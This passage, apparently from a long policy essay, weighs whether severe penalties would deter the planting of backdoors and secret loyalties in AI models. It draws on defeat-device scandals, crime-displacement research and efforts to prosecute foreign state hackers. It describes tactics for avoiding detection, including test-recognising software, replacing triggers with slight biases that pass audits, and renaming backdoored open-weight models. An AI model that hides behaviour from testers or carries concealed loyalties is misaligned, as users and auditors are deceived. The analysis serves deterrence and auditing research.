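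Even if all of this is true, it amounts to sabotage rather than a backdoor, since ByteDance does not allege that he taught a model any hidden behaviour. Disrupted training is also much easier to notice than a backdoor, because the model fails to improve. ByteDance dismissed him and sued months later, for a sum that The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) calls unusually large for a claim against an intern.

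The accusation did not immediately end his standing as a researcher. In December 2024 a paper he co-wrote won an award at one of the main AI conferences, according to Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*. The research dated from before the dispute, so the award is weak evidence of whether anyone would hire him. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that exposure alone would ruin an AI engineer. Companies short of talent may forgive a lot, especially if the facts remain in dispute.

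### Engines that recognised the test

A defeat device is software or hardware that weakens a vehicle's pollution controls outside the official test. In October 1998, seven manufacturers with 95% of the American market for heavy diesel engines settled government charges that they had put such software in 1.3 million engines. On the road, the engines emitted up to three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998) dates the earliest of them to 1988. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered the problem in 1997, when it tested one of the engines.

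The settlement cost the companies more than $1 billion, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in the history of American environmental law. The government had already settled with General Motors in 1995, and with Honda and Ford earlier in 1998, over other defeat devices. Attorney General Janet Reno warned other polluters that they "had better take note of these record penalties" (*PREPARED REMARKS OF ATTORNEY GENERAL JANET RENO*, 1998). The manufacturers denied wrongdoing and, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*, argued that the EPA had known about their designs.

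Eight years later, engineers at Volkswagen began work on a diesel car for the American market. They realised they could not meet the new pollution limits and still make a car that enough people would buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how they wrote software to cheat the official tests. The software detected the tests' published pattern of speeds and switched the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

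Volkswagen had several opportunities to stop. Some staff objected at the start, but a manager approved the plan. In 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was wearing them out. They explained this to two senior colleagues, who both encouraged them to keep hiding the software. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel. They sent this change to cars already on the road and described it as an improvement to durability.

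In March of that year, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars on the road that were far worse than the official results. Volkswagen spent the next 18 months blaming technical faults, and employees destroyed documents. The company confessed in 2015. The software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

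The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. With refits, legal costs and other fines, the scandal had cost it more than €32 billion by 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024).

American prosecutors charged Volkswagen and six of its managers and employees, but could arrest only Oliver Schmidt, who was visiting Florida. A judge sentenced him to seven years. His superior, Heinz-Jakob Neusser, was in Germany, where a court sentenced him to one year and three months in May 2025, according to ARA's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025). The two men's conduct and charges differed, but anyone at Volkswagen who compared their sentences would have learned mainly to avoid traveling to the United States.

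### The second Cummins case

Cummins was one of the seven engine makers in the 1998 settlement. In January 2024 the American government announced that the company would pay more than $2 billion in total, including a $1.675 billion civil penalty, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to*, more than 630,000 pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices in their engine software. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether Cummins had cheated deliberately.

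The 1998 settlement broke records, but it is a poor test of whether severe penalties work because the penalty was small for each engine. Divided among 1.3 million engines, $83.4 million comes to $64 each. Most of the remaining money paid for cleaner engines, recalls and new testing, part of which the companies would have needed to fund anyway to obey the law. The 2024 penalty was about $2,660 per truck, roughly 20 times as much after inflation, and Volkswagen's American penalties came to about $7,300 per car.

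The two cases were also many years apart. The people who ran Cummins in 1998 had probably moved on by the time its engineers designed the 2013 engines, and those who replaced them may not have remembered the settlement. Unlike a person with a criminal record, a company can eventually have no one left who remembers the penalty. EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* also lists two agreements, made between the two cases, that resolved disputes with the company, at least one of them about whether Cummins was complying with the original terms.

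Events after 2015 are harder to reconcile with deterrence. That year the EPA warned all manufacturers that it would look for defeat devices with tests they could not predict, and in January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty. Yet new trucks continued to carry Cummins's illegal software until model year 2019. Cummins may have believed that the software was legal or that nobody would find it.

Another possible reason is that companies had little to gain by stopping. A company that has already sold several hundred thousand trucks with a defeat device faces an enormous penalty for those trucks whatever it does next, and a sudden change in the new model might attract attention. An AI company with a secret loyalty in a model already in use would have the same problem, since customers might notice that the next version gave different advice. Heavier penalties don't help unless the company can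 reduce them substantially by confessing.

However, none of the corporate cases here began after Volkswagen's confession. Its €32 billion bill may have deterred other companies, but so may the EPA's new tests, or later cases may not have come to light yet. Because penalties and testing became tougher at about the same time, these cases can't separate the effect of harsher penalties from that of a higher chance of being caught.

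### Who found the hidden code

| Case | Time undetected | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Tipton, lottery | 6 years until a suspicious claim, about 10 until investigators found the code | Attempts to collect a prize, then co-workers | Up to 25 years in prison; paroled after about 5 |
| David Tinley, Siemens | About 2 years | Staff who needed his password | 6 months in prison |
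| Davis Lu, Eaton | At least 5 weeks | The logic bomb went off | 4 years in prison |
| ByteDance intern (alleged) | At most about 3 months | Not public | Dismissal and a lawsuit for 8 million yuan |
| Seven diesel engine makers | Up to 9 years | Government test of one engine | $83.4 million; over $1 billion in total |
| Volkswagen | About 5 years, then 18 months of denial | University road tests | $4.3 billion in US penalties; over €32 billion in total |
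| Cummins | Not public; trucks from 7 model years | Government tests under unusual conditions | $1.675 billion; over $2 billion in total |

As far as anyone has reported, no routine audit found any of this code. Tipton's software had been through an outside check, and all the engines had passed their official tests. In the three corporate cases, somebody measured what the engines did under conditions the makers had not prepared for, without having to read the software first.

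The emissions case is only partly encouraging for people who test AI models. A defeat device lowers emissions during the official test but lets them rise almost all the rest of the time, so anyone who drove the car with a portable meter could catch it. A backdoor with a rare trigger is harder to catch because the system works normally almost all the time. The lottery code worked this way, and it went undetected until somebody tried to collect the money. A broad secret loyalty would show up in ordinary use, as the excess emissions did, but there is no legal limit on favouritism to measure it against.

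Colleagues helped to catch Tipton and Tinley. At Volkswagen, a whole team of engineers knew about the software, but there is no sign that any of them told the authorities in the years before outsiders tested the cars. Colleagues may be more likely to keep a secret when the project comes from management and exposure would get them all in trouble. A chief executive's secret loyalty therefore looks less likely to be exposed than a lone employee's backdoor, even if more people know about it.

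### The cases nobody found

The table includes only cases that somebody discovered, so it can't show whether the penalties deterred other companies. If 20 other manufacturers had planned something similar, there would be no court records whether Volkswagen's losses persuaded them to abandon their plans or they went ahead and hid their software successfully.

The routes of discovery are misleading in the same way. Suppose employees plant 100 pieces of hidden code, of which 20 eventually break something and 80 do what their authors want without breaking anything. If companies discover 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, the record will contain 18 cases in which the code broke something and four in which it didn't. Hidden code would seem to usually break something and be discovered, even though 78 of the 100 pieces would still be in place. The times in the table are probably also too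 short, since code that stays hidden for 30 years would not yet be in it.

The number of discovered cases depends on how the law defines a defeat device. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën contained unlawful defeat devices. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the judge held that a device counts only if its purpose is to make the pollution controls work differently when it senses a test. The claimants' lawyers said that courts elsewhere in Europe use a much broader definition. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal in October, though they can still ask the Court of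 Appeal directly.

The same engine software could therefore be fraud in one country and a legitimate design in another. Any future count of AI backdoors will also depend on the definition used. DeepSeek's tendency to write worse code for Tibetan customers would count under a definition based on what a model does, but not under one that required proof of why the model does it.

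## If planting AI backdoors were severely punished, where would the behaviour go?

Some backdoor planting would stop and some would move. Studies of other crimes usually find partial displacement, and often none. But most of them concern burglary and street crime, and some people who plant backdoors can change country or method far more easily than a burglar can.

### Six ways for a crime to move

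Criminologists distinguish six forms of displacement. A burglar who meets new locks may try another street (place), wait until police patrols end (time), climb through a window instead of forcing the door (method), break into shops instead of homes (target) or take up car theft (offence). In the sixth form, a different offender takes the opportunity the burglar gave up. Crime sometimes also falls in unprotected streets, an effect called diffusion of benefits, because offenders overestimate how far the new measures reach.

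*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 572 tests for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests and diffusion of benefits in 27%, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, which breaks the results down by form.

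| Form | Tests | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Complete displacement seems to be rare. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the two amounts, and on average less crime moved to other places than the measures prevented. John Eck's earlier review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in only three.

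Later reviews broadly agree. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of policing aimed at particular places and found that nearby crime was at least as likely to fall as to rise. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that displacement was also uncommon in 43 studies of larger areas. *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, reports a higher figure, with signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies. The gap may arise because Guerette and Bowers counted individual tests, five or six per study, so a study could easily show displacement in one test and none in the others. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, but warns that many of the studies had weak designs.

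For backdoors, the forms of displacement that matter most are probably changes of method and changes of offender, but evidence on both is limited. Only 49 of the 572 tests looked at method, and the table has no row for offenders. CREST found only one case where the offenders changed, at the port of Rotterdam. After the port tightened its security, employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or handing over access cards.

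The reviews may also understate displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that researchers may miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or to an offence that is harder to detect, and people who plant backdoors could do both.

### When the law changes instead of the locks

These reviews mostly cover physical measures and policing, with little on heavier sentences. An offender has to go further to escape a national law than a new lock, because the law covers every house in the country and the lock protects only one.

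Some offenders apparently move to avoid severe penalties. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, the study that linked California's three-strikes law to more violent crime, also found that among those who reoffended, the share who did so outside California rose by 6 percentage points for people facing a second strike and 8.5 points for those facing a third. Nevada and Arizona were the most common destinations. Reoffending still fell overall, so the moves cancelled only part of the benefit. The true shift may be larger, because a crime in another state entered the data only if that state asked for the person's records. Roodman's objection to how the study counted strikes applies to these estimates too.

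Foreign bribery resembles a backdoor more closely, since it takes planning and both sides want to hide it. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its members, now 46 countries, to punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad. In 2010 the members began to review each country's enforcement, and the number of cases they brought rose from 259 in the five years before to 641 in the five years after. *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) found that companies from the reviewed countries then bribed less, but that their competitors from other countries bribed more. Where the two groups seldom competed, total bribery fell. At the highest levels of competition, the competitors added nearly twice as many bribery cases as the companies from reviewed countries gave up.

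The review raised the risk of prosecution without lengthening anybody's sentence, so this is evidence about the certainty of punishment rather than its severity. The bribery was displaced because a rival's bribe is more likely to win the contract when one company stops paying. Most backdoors don't work this way. For example, a foreign spy agency gains nothing extra when an angry engineer decides against sabotage. Paid favouritism might work this way, because if one AI company stopped secretly steering users towards products whose makers paid for it, those makers could pay another company instead.

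Some companies covered by the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention also seem to have changed how they bribe. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* summarises a study of foreign investors in Vietnam, in which companies could avoid punishment by bribing through an intermediary. Crippa and colleagues add that companies from countries that enforced the Convention were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local firms.

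### What each offender might do instead

Nobody has studied how people who plant backdoors respond to a new law, so what follows is inference. It is based on three factors that, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with an alternative and a nearby opportunity.

Of the people who might plant a backdoor, an employee with a grudge seems the least likely to switch to another offence. People who offend out of emotion often stop once the situation changes, and this employee's access comes with the job. The employee might delete files instead, which would hurt the company but be obvious within hours, so nobody would keep using a corrupted model for years.

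If an employee working for a foreign intelligence service refuses to plant a backdoor, the service will still want one, and could approach a contractor or a company that sells training data. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet the data for the later stages of training less strictly than the web text they use at the start, and say that suppliers still need better ways to prove their data is clean. This would be the reverse of what happened in Rotterdam, because pressure on insiders would push the offence outwards. An attempt through a supplier is more likely to fail, though, because the supplier's workers usually can't see how the developer filters its data.

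An executive could replace an explicit trigger with a slight bias that might pass as an accident. Broad political bias is easy to detect, but a slight bias on a narrow subject is harder. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned Tibet, against the usual 19%, probably by accident. By a standard calculation, a tester who already suspected that mentioning Tibet mattered would need about 400 answers to prompts with the word and 400 to prompts without it to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference that large. A bias half that size would do roughly half the harm per answer, but the tester would need about 1,550 answers of each kind, nearly four times as many.

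A slight bias is a poor substitute for a backdoor when someone needs a model to do one particular thing, such as make a drone hold its fire. It would suit an executive who wants to nudge public opinion or sell more products, but that executive could also legally disclose the bias. An assistant that openly favours its maker's products does less harm than one that does so secretly, because users can allow for the bias.

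A company could also train the model in a country without such a law. This requires staff and computers abroad, and it adds people who might reveal the backdoor. If the law also punished anyone who knowingly supplied a backdoored model in the home country, the company would gain little by training abroad.

People who publish altered open-weight models can easily move to a foreign website and use a new name, and their users can still download the model from anywhere. A joint report on Chinese AI models by two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes how someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere among the American firms that have used Chinese open-weight models,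 for work that included customer assistance and coding. Using a Chinese model doesn't imply a backdoor, but these examples show that an offender abroad can reach American users. A backdoor planted from abroad would be about as harmful as the domestic one it replaced.

Strangers who post poisoned text could move just as easily, but many may not bother. Someone who does it as a joke has little motivation, and the reviews suggest that casual offenders tend to give up when a crime becomes riskier.

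Severe penalties would probably raise state-backed groups' share of all backdoors, even if those groups planted no more than before. Suppose employees and foreign states each plant ten backdoors a year, and a new law cuts the employees' number to four. The states' share rises from 50% to 71%, though they still plant ten. The law would displace backdoor planting to states only if it led them to do something extra, such as offering protection to hackers who had previously worked alone. The resulting backdoors could be much worse than the ones they replaced, since a state has more money and patience than a lone hacker.

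Waiting for a better time looks like the least promising response. CREST found that offenders waited mostly when they thought a patrol was temporary, whereas a criminal law normally stays in force.

### When partial displacement is a gain, and when it is a loss

CREST points out that displacement does not mean a measure has failed, because the displaced crimes may be fewer or less serious. A simple rule combines the two. Let s be the share of deterred offenders who switch to a substitute instead of stopping, and h the harm that the average substitute does compared with the original offence. The law reduces total harm if:

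s × h < 1

Suppose 100 people a year each plant a backdoor, and a new law deters 40 of them. Of those 40, 25 stop altogether and 15 switch to other harmful acts, so s, the share who switch, is 0.375. If the substitutes are as harmful as the backdoors they replace, total harm falls by a quarter.

Suppose investigators find an ordinary backdoor after one year and a substitute after four, and each does the same harm for every year it stays in use. Then h is 4 and s × h is 1.5. The 60 ordinary backdoors do 60 units of harm and the 15 substitutes do another 60, so total harm rises from 100 to 120 even though the number of backdoors falls by a quarter. This assumes that the 60 undeterred offenders carry on as before. If the heavier penalty also makes them hide better, as the avoidance model predicts, total harm is higher still.

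By this rule, a severe law would help most with aggrieved employees, because few of them would switch. It would do little about people who publish altered models, because s could be close to 1 and h is about 1. For executives, the result depends on how long a slight bias survives, which nobody knows.

### How to tell deterrence from displacement

A fall in the number of discovered backdoors could have several explanations. Suppose offenders plant 20 a year in models trained in one country, and investigators find 10. After a new law, investigators find 7 a year. The table gives four possible explanations and the observation that would support each.

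| What happened | Planted at home | Planted abroad | What else investigators would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 14 | No change | Random audits find fewer backdoors at home and no more abroad |
| Move abroad | 14 | 6 more | The same audits find more backdoors in foreign models |
| Better hiding | 20 | No change | Better scanners later find backdoors that the old ones missed |
| Fewer audits | 20 | No change | Discoveries per audited model stay the same |

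Auditors would have to choose models at random and use the same tools each year. Otherwise a popular new scanner could cause a rise in discoveries unrelated to the law. Random selection might also extend deterrence to more models, because offenders couldn't tell which ones would be audited.

If developers keep copies of their AI models, auditors can use better tools years later to examine models from before and after the law in the same way, which researchers can't do with burglaries. Auditors can also check their own detection rate by asking colleagues to hide backdoors in test models. If that rate held steady, weaker auditing would be an unlikely explanation for a fall in the number of backdoors found, although real offenders may hide their work better than colleagues do.

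If people planting backdoors switched from triggers to slight biases, auditors would find fewer triggers and more unexplained biases. Models also pick up biases by accident, so auditors would need to compare the trend with the one in countries that had not changed their law.

Research on bribery offers another method. A country that prosecutes its own companies more actively will seem more corrupt in a simple count of cases. Crippa and colleagues therefore used only the 658 cases, out of 1,445, that first came to light outside the company's home country. Researchers could likewise count only the backdoors in American models that foreign auditors found first, provided that foreign auditing stayed about the same.

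Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used a survey that let managers report bribery without admitting to it. Half the respondents receive a list of harmless activities, and the other half receive the same list plus bribery. Everyone says only how many items apply to them, and the difference between the two averages gives the share who bribed. The method works even if no one gets caught, but only for fairly common offences. If one engineer in 1,000 had planted a backdoor, the survey would need millions of respondents. It would work better for something like unrecorded changes to training runs, which could serve as an early warning.

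Trends by country of origin will be misleading if auditors classify models by where the seller is based. Suppose an American start-up renames a foreign model that contains a backdoor. If auditors record the model as American, backdoor planting that has moved abroad will look like a failure of deterrence at home. To avoid this error, they would have to trace each product back to the model it was built from, which the House Homeland Security Committee considers far harder than locating equipment. Comparing the weights can help when both models are public, but not when the start-up keeps its version on its own servers.

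## Can penalties reach foreign offenders and governments?

Penalties can reach foreign contractors who travel and foreign companies that want to do business abroad. They rarely reach serving intelligence officers, and no criminal court can imprison a government. Since governments have the most resources for planting backdoors, this is a serious gap in any policy that relies on punishment.

No country is known to have extradited anyone over an AI backdoor, so most of the evidence comes from hacking on behalf of states. That evidence probably makes backdoors look easier to punish than they are, because a hacker has to break into the victim's computers and often leaves traces there, while someone who posts poisoned text never accesses those computers.

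### How a foreign case reaches court

Suppose a contractor in Shanghai poisons an American coding model for a Chinese intelligence service. Prosecutors charge people rather than countries, so investigators must trace the backdoor to him personally, which can take years. Within weeks of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea but named no individuals. American prosecutors charged one man in 2018 (Hinck and Maurer, *Persistent Enforcement*, 2020).

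The evidence also has to be usable in a public trial. An intercepted phone call might convince a president, but it may be inadmissible, or using it may show the other side how spies got it. Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought prosecutors would find it hugely difficult to prove the first such charges, against five Chinese officers in 2014, without revealing a lot about how the United States spies on China.

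If a grand jury finds probable cause, it issues an indictment, and prosecutors must decide whether to publish it. If they do, victims learn who attacked them, but the contractor also learns that he risks arrest if he leaves China. If they keep it secret, he may travel to a country whose police will arrest him. A court there then decides whether the extradition treaty covers the case, and a minister usually makes the final decision. An American jury can hear the evidence only after he is extradited, and prosecutors must then prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

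Even friendly countries can take months to hand over a suspect. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged Chinese contract hacker, in July 2025, and Italy handed him over nine months later. Wilde and Landi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describe police cooperation as typically impossible with adversaries and cumbersome even with allies.

### Why a country may refuse

Many countries do not extradite their own citizens. Russia's constitution and China's extradition law forbid it, and neither country has an extradition treaty with the United States. Germany extradites its citizens only to other EU members and international courts, which helped keep several Volkswagen managers out of American prisons. States usually justify such rules by arguing that they should protect their citizens from foreign courts and can try them at home for crimes committed abroad. Treaties therefore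 often require a country that refuses to extradite a citizen to consider prosecuting them itself. That could work for a German engineer who plants a backdoor for money, but not for an offender whose own government ordered the backdoor.

Extradition also normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. In 2000 a Filipino student, Onel de Guzman, was the main suspect behind the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers worldwide. The Philippines had no law against writing or releasing such a program, so prosecutors there dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him.

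In extradition cases, courts generally ask whether the person's conduct would be a crime in both countries, even if each country gives the offense a different name. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, in 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that this would not have been a crime in Canada, which had no comparable sanctions on Iran at the time. A Canadian judge rejected the argument in 2020 because lying to a bank in a way that puts it at risk is fraud in both countries.

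Sabotaging an employer's model would probably satisfy dual criminality in most countries with a computer-crime law, but an executive building a secret loyalty into the company's own product often would not. If the United States alone made the executive's act a crime, it could try executives who live there but would struggle to extradite those who live abroad, whatever the maximum sentence.

State officials may also claim immunity. An accredited diplomat is immune from prosecution in the host country, and a serving head of government is immune in all foreign national courts. Lower-ranking officials can argue that their acts were official, but it is unsettled whether that protects someone who secretly commits sabotage in another country. Goldsmith wrote that American courts were "all over the place" on immunity for foreign state actors in criminal cases. A contractor would have a weaker claim,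 and his government could hardly support that claim without admitting that it had hired him.

Catching officers in the act doesn't guarantee a trial either. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, describes how four Russian military intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports in April 2018. Dutch authorities detained them beside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog, with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The authorities kept the equipment and put the men on a plane to Moscow. American prosecutors didn't charge the four until that October. Hinck and Maurer suspect that the charges weren't ready in April. In a different case, Swedish prosecutors declined to charge Russian officers because they had acted for their government.

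### Ninety-three people charged, about six arrested

Hinck and Maurer counted 24 American cases since 2014 against foreigners suspected of hacking or running online influence campaigns for a state. Prosecutors had charged 93 people, and police had arrested five or six of them (6%). The arrests Hinck and Maurer describe include those of a Chinese businessman in Canada, an Iranian in Turkey, and a hacker for hire in Canada who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo. None of the people they name as arrested for hacking was a serving officer.

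Most operations never lead to charges. Machtiger cites a database of 155 suspected state operations against American targets between 2005 and 2020, compared with 15 indictments. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, counted 39 American hacking indictments since 2014, 14 of them against state-backed hackers. These counts are lower than Hinck and Maurer's partly because the sources define a state-backed case differently.

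If one operation in ten leads to an indictment and 6% of the people charged are arrested, the chance of arrest is about 0.6%. This estimate is rough because one indictment can cover several operations, which makes the figure too low, and the database omits undetected operations, which makes it too high. For a serving officer who plants a well-hidden backdoor, the earlier guess of a 0.1% chance of punishment doesn't look too low.

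Hinck and Maurer nevertheless support such charges. They accept that indictments don't seem to hurt hostile states enough to make them stop. They compare bringing them to fighting organised crime, where the police keep up the pressure without expecting to win, and call this approach "persistent enforcement". An indictment contains detailed evidence, which helps other companies defend themselves and helps allies join in condemning the attack. The people charged can no longer safely visit or do business in countries that cooperate with the United States, and intelligence services may not want to hire them again. One Chinese contractor, Boyusec, disbanded a month after prosecutors published charges against three of its employees.

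Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, call the strategy "a magnificent failure". In their view, stolen technology worth billions of dollars matters far more to China than a travel ban on a few officers. They also argue that a government looks defenceless when it names thieves but doesn't punish them, which encourages other countries to steal too. Williams repeated the criticism in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers*, after the United States charged Chinese officers over the theft of millions of Americans' credit records.

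In September 2015, sixteen months after the first indictment, China's president Xi Jinping promised not to support hacking for commercial gain, and security companies reported a large drop in thefts from American firms. Hinck and Maurer think the indictment helped bring about the promise. Goldsmith and Williams offer two other explanations for the drop, that Xi was cracking down on officials who hacked for private profit and that the hackers had become better at hiding their tracks. By late 2017 thefts were rising again, which some researchers cited by Hinck and Maurer blamed on a shift of the work from the army to the civilian Ministry of State Security.

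If that account is right, the pressure led China to use different people and conceal their work better, and a severe backdoor law risks the same response. But several things changed in China at once, so we can't tell how much the indictment contributed. The threat of tariffs and sanctions may also have mattered more to Xi than the fate of five officers.

The two sides largely agree on whether charges deter governments, but they dispute whether publicity is worth having without arrests. For an AI backdoor it probably is, because users would learn from an indictment which model to stop using. However, the next offender would also learn from it how investigators had traced the last one.

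### Arrests at airports and hotels

Several arrests in 2025 and 2026 show that foreign hackers risk arrest when they travel. Police detained Xu in Milan as he got off a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. Prosecutors allege that Chinese intelligence officers directed him to steal COVID-19 research, and that he took part in a campaign that compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. He has pleaded not guilty and says the police detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

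Denis Obrezko, a Russian, entered Thailand on 30 October 2025, and police arrested him in Phuket a week later (Michigan Public, 2025). By June 2026 he was in an American court, charged with conspiring in a cyber-espionage campaign, according to the Reuters journalist Nate Raymond. Also in June, police in Montenegro arrested Amir Barati, a citizen of Iran and Turkey. ABC News' *Iranian national extradited to US by Montenegro over alleged $3.4B cyberattack case* (2026) says he is accused of attacking more than 150 American universities, starting in 2013. Zero Day's *Arrest of Iranian Hacker Spotlights Iran's Movement into Economic Espionage* notes that his case may be connected to charges against nine other Iranians in 2018, although that indictment did not name him.

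Some counts in the indictment of Xu and his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, carry up to 20 years in prison. Zhang is still free, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. The difference is probably that Xu flew to Italy. Doubling the maximum sentence would not have affected Zhang unless it had also made some country more willing to arrest him.

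The arrests may still deter some contractors, who can refuse the work more easily than an officer can refuse an order. A programmer in Shanghai might decide that a government contract isn't worth giving up foreign holidays for life. Others will take the contract and avoid travelling abroad. Eckel writes in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* that detentions of Russian hackers abroad have become relatively rare, and that Obrezko, who used to work for Russia's security service, appears to have been careless. Detentions could be rarer because fewer hackers travel, because they choose safer destinations or because fewer countries are willing to help.

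The Justice Department says that China buys stolen data from a large network of private companies to obscure its own role. In 2025 the department charged eight employees of one such company, i-Soon, and two police officers. If arrests made this work less attractive, Chinese agencies could pay contractors more or return the hacking to their own staff, who would be even harder to reach.

Negotiations also tend to shorten long sentences for foreign agents. Roman Seleznev, a Russian credit card thief whom American agents seized in the Maldives, received 27 years in 2017 but went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, after about ten years in custody. Hinck and Maurer describe an Iranian hacker whom President Obama pardoned as part of negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium extradited for trying to steal aviation secrets, received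 20 years in 2022 and reportedly returned to China in an exchange two years later. A longer sentence may mainly give the other government more reason to arrange an exchange.

The country that makes the arrest can also face retaliation. Days after Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians, and it released them when she was allowed to go home in 2021. China denied that the cases were linked. A government that expects similar treatment may let a wanted hacker leave rather than arrest him.

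### Companies and their money

A foreign company is easier to punish than a foreign officer if it has customers, bank accounts or staff within reach. In November 2026 a jury in New York convicted Huawei and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts, including fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but acquitted them of racketeering and obstruction of justice (Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing will not take place until September 2027 (Morales (2026), in *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*), almost nine years after Meng's arrest. The case shows that a large Chinese company will appear in an American court to defend itself, although the charges did not involve a backdoor.

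A foreign company with little to lose may still appear in court to see the prosecution's evidence. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two Russian companies, both called Concord, with funding a campaign to influence the 2016 election. One of them hired American lawyers and demanded to see the evidence, while its owner stayed in Russia. Prosecutors dropped the charges against both companies in 2020 because a trial would have exposed sensitive information with no prospect of real punishment. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*, treat this as a new obstacle to the whole policy of charging foreign hackers. A front company that had planted a backdoor could use the same tactic to learn how investigators found the backdoor.

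The US Treasury can impose financial sanctions without proving its case at trial. These sanctions can freeze a foreigner's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with that person. There is some evidence that sanctions change how offenders behave, but less that sanctions make them stop offending.

In December 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian gang that stole from bank accounts and extorted money with ransomware. Victims who paid the gang then risked breaking American law. The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to Evil Corp had switched from ransomware that only they used to LockBit, which many gangs shared, probably so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. The sanctions disrupted the gang by making it give up its own tools, but it responded by hiding its identity.

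Makers of commercial spyware seem to have reacted in a similar way. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind Predator, a program that governments buy to spy on phones. Another security company, Recorded Future, found that activity on Predator's servers fell after the sanctions and earlier publicity. Six months later the servers were active again, with an extra layer of servers added to conceal which country was using them.

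Both examples concern businesses that need payments from outsiders. Sanctions might work about as well against a company that sells poisoned training data or altered models. They would do much less to an intelligence service, which pays for its backdoors from its own budget. Governments also hesitate to sanction important trading partners. In December 2018, according to reports cited by Goldsmith and Williams, the Treasury blocked sanctions on Chinese companies over a huge hacking campaign because it feared harming trade talks. The United States has since sanctioned several Chinese companies over hacking, so the threat is now more credible.

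### What international rules require

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually bring Russia and China into the same system of police cooperation as Western countries. Both have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and Britain but not the United States. Signing doesn't bind a country to the treaty's duties, and the convention takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

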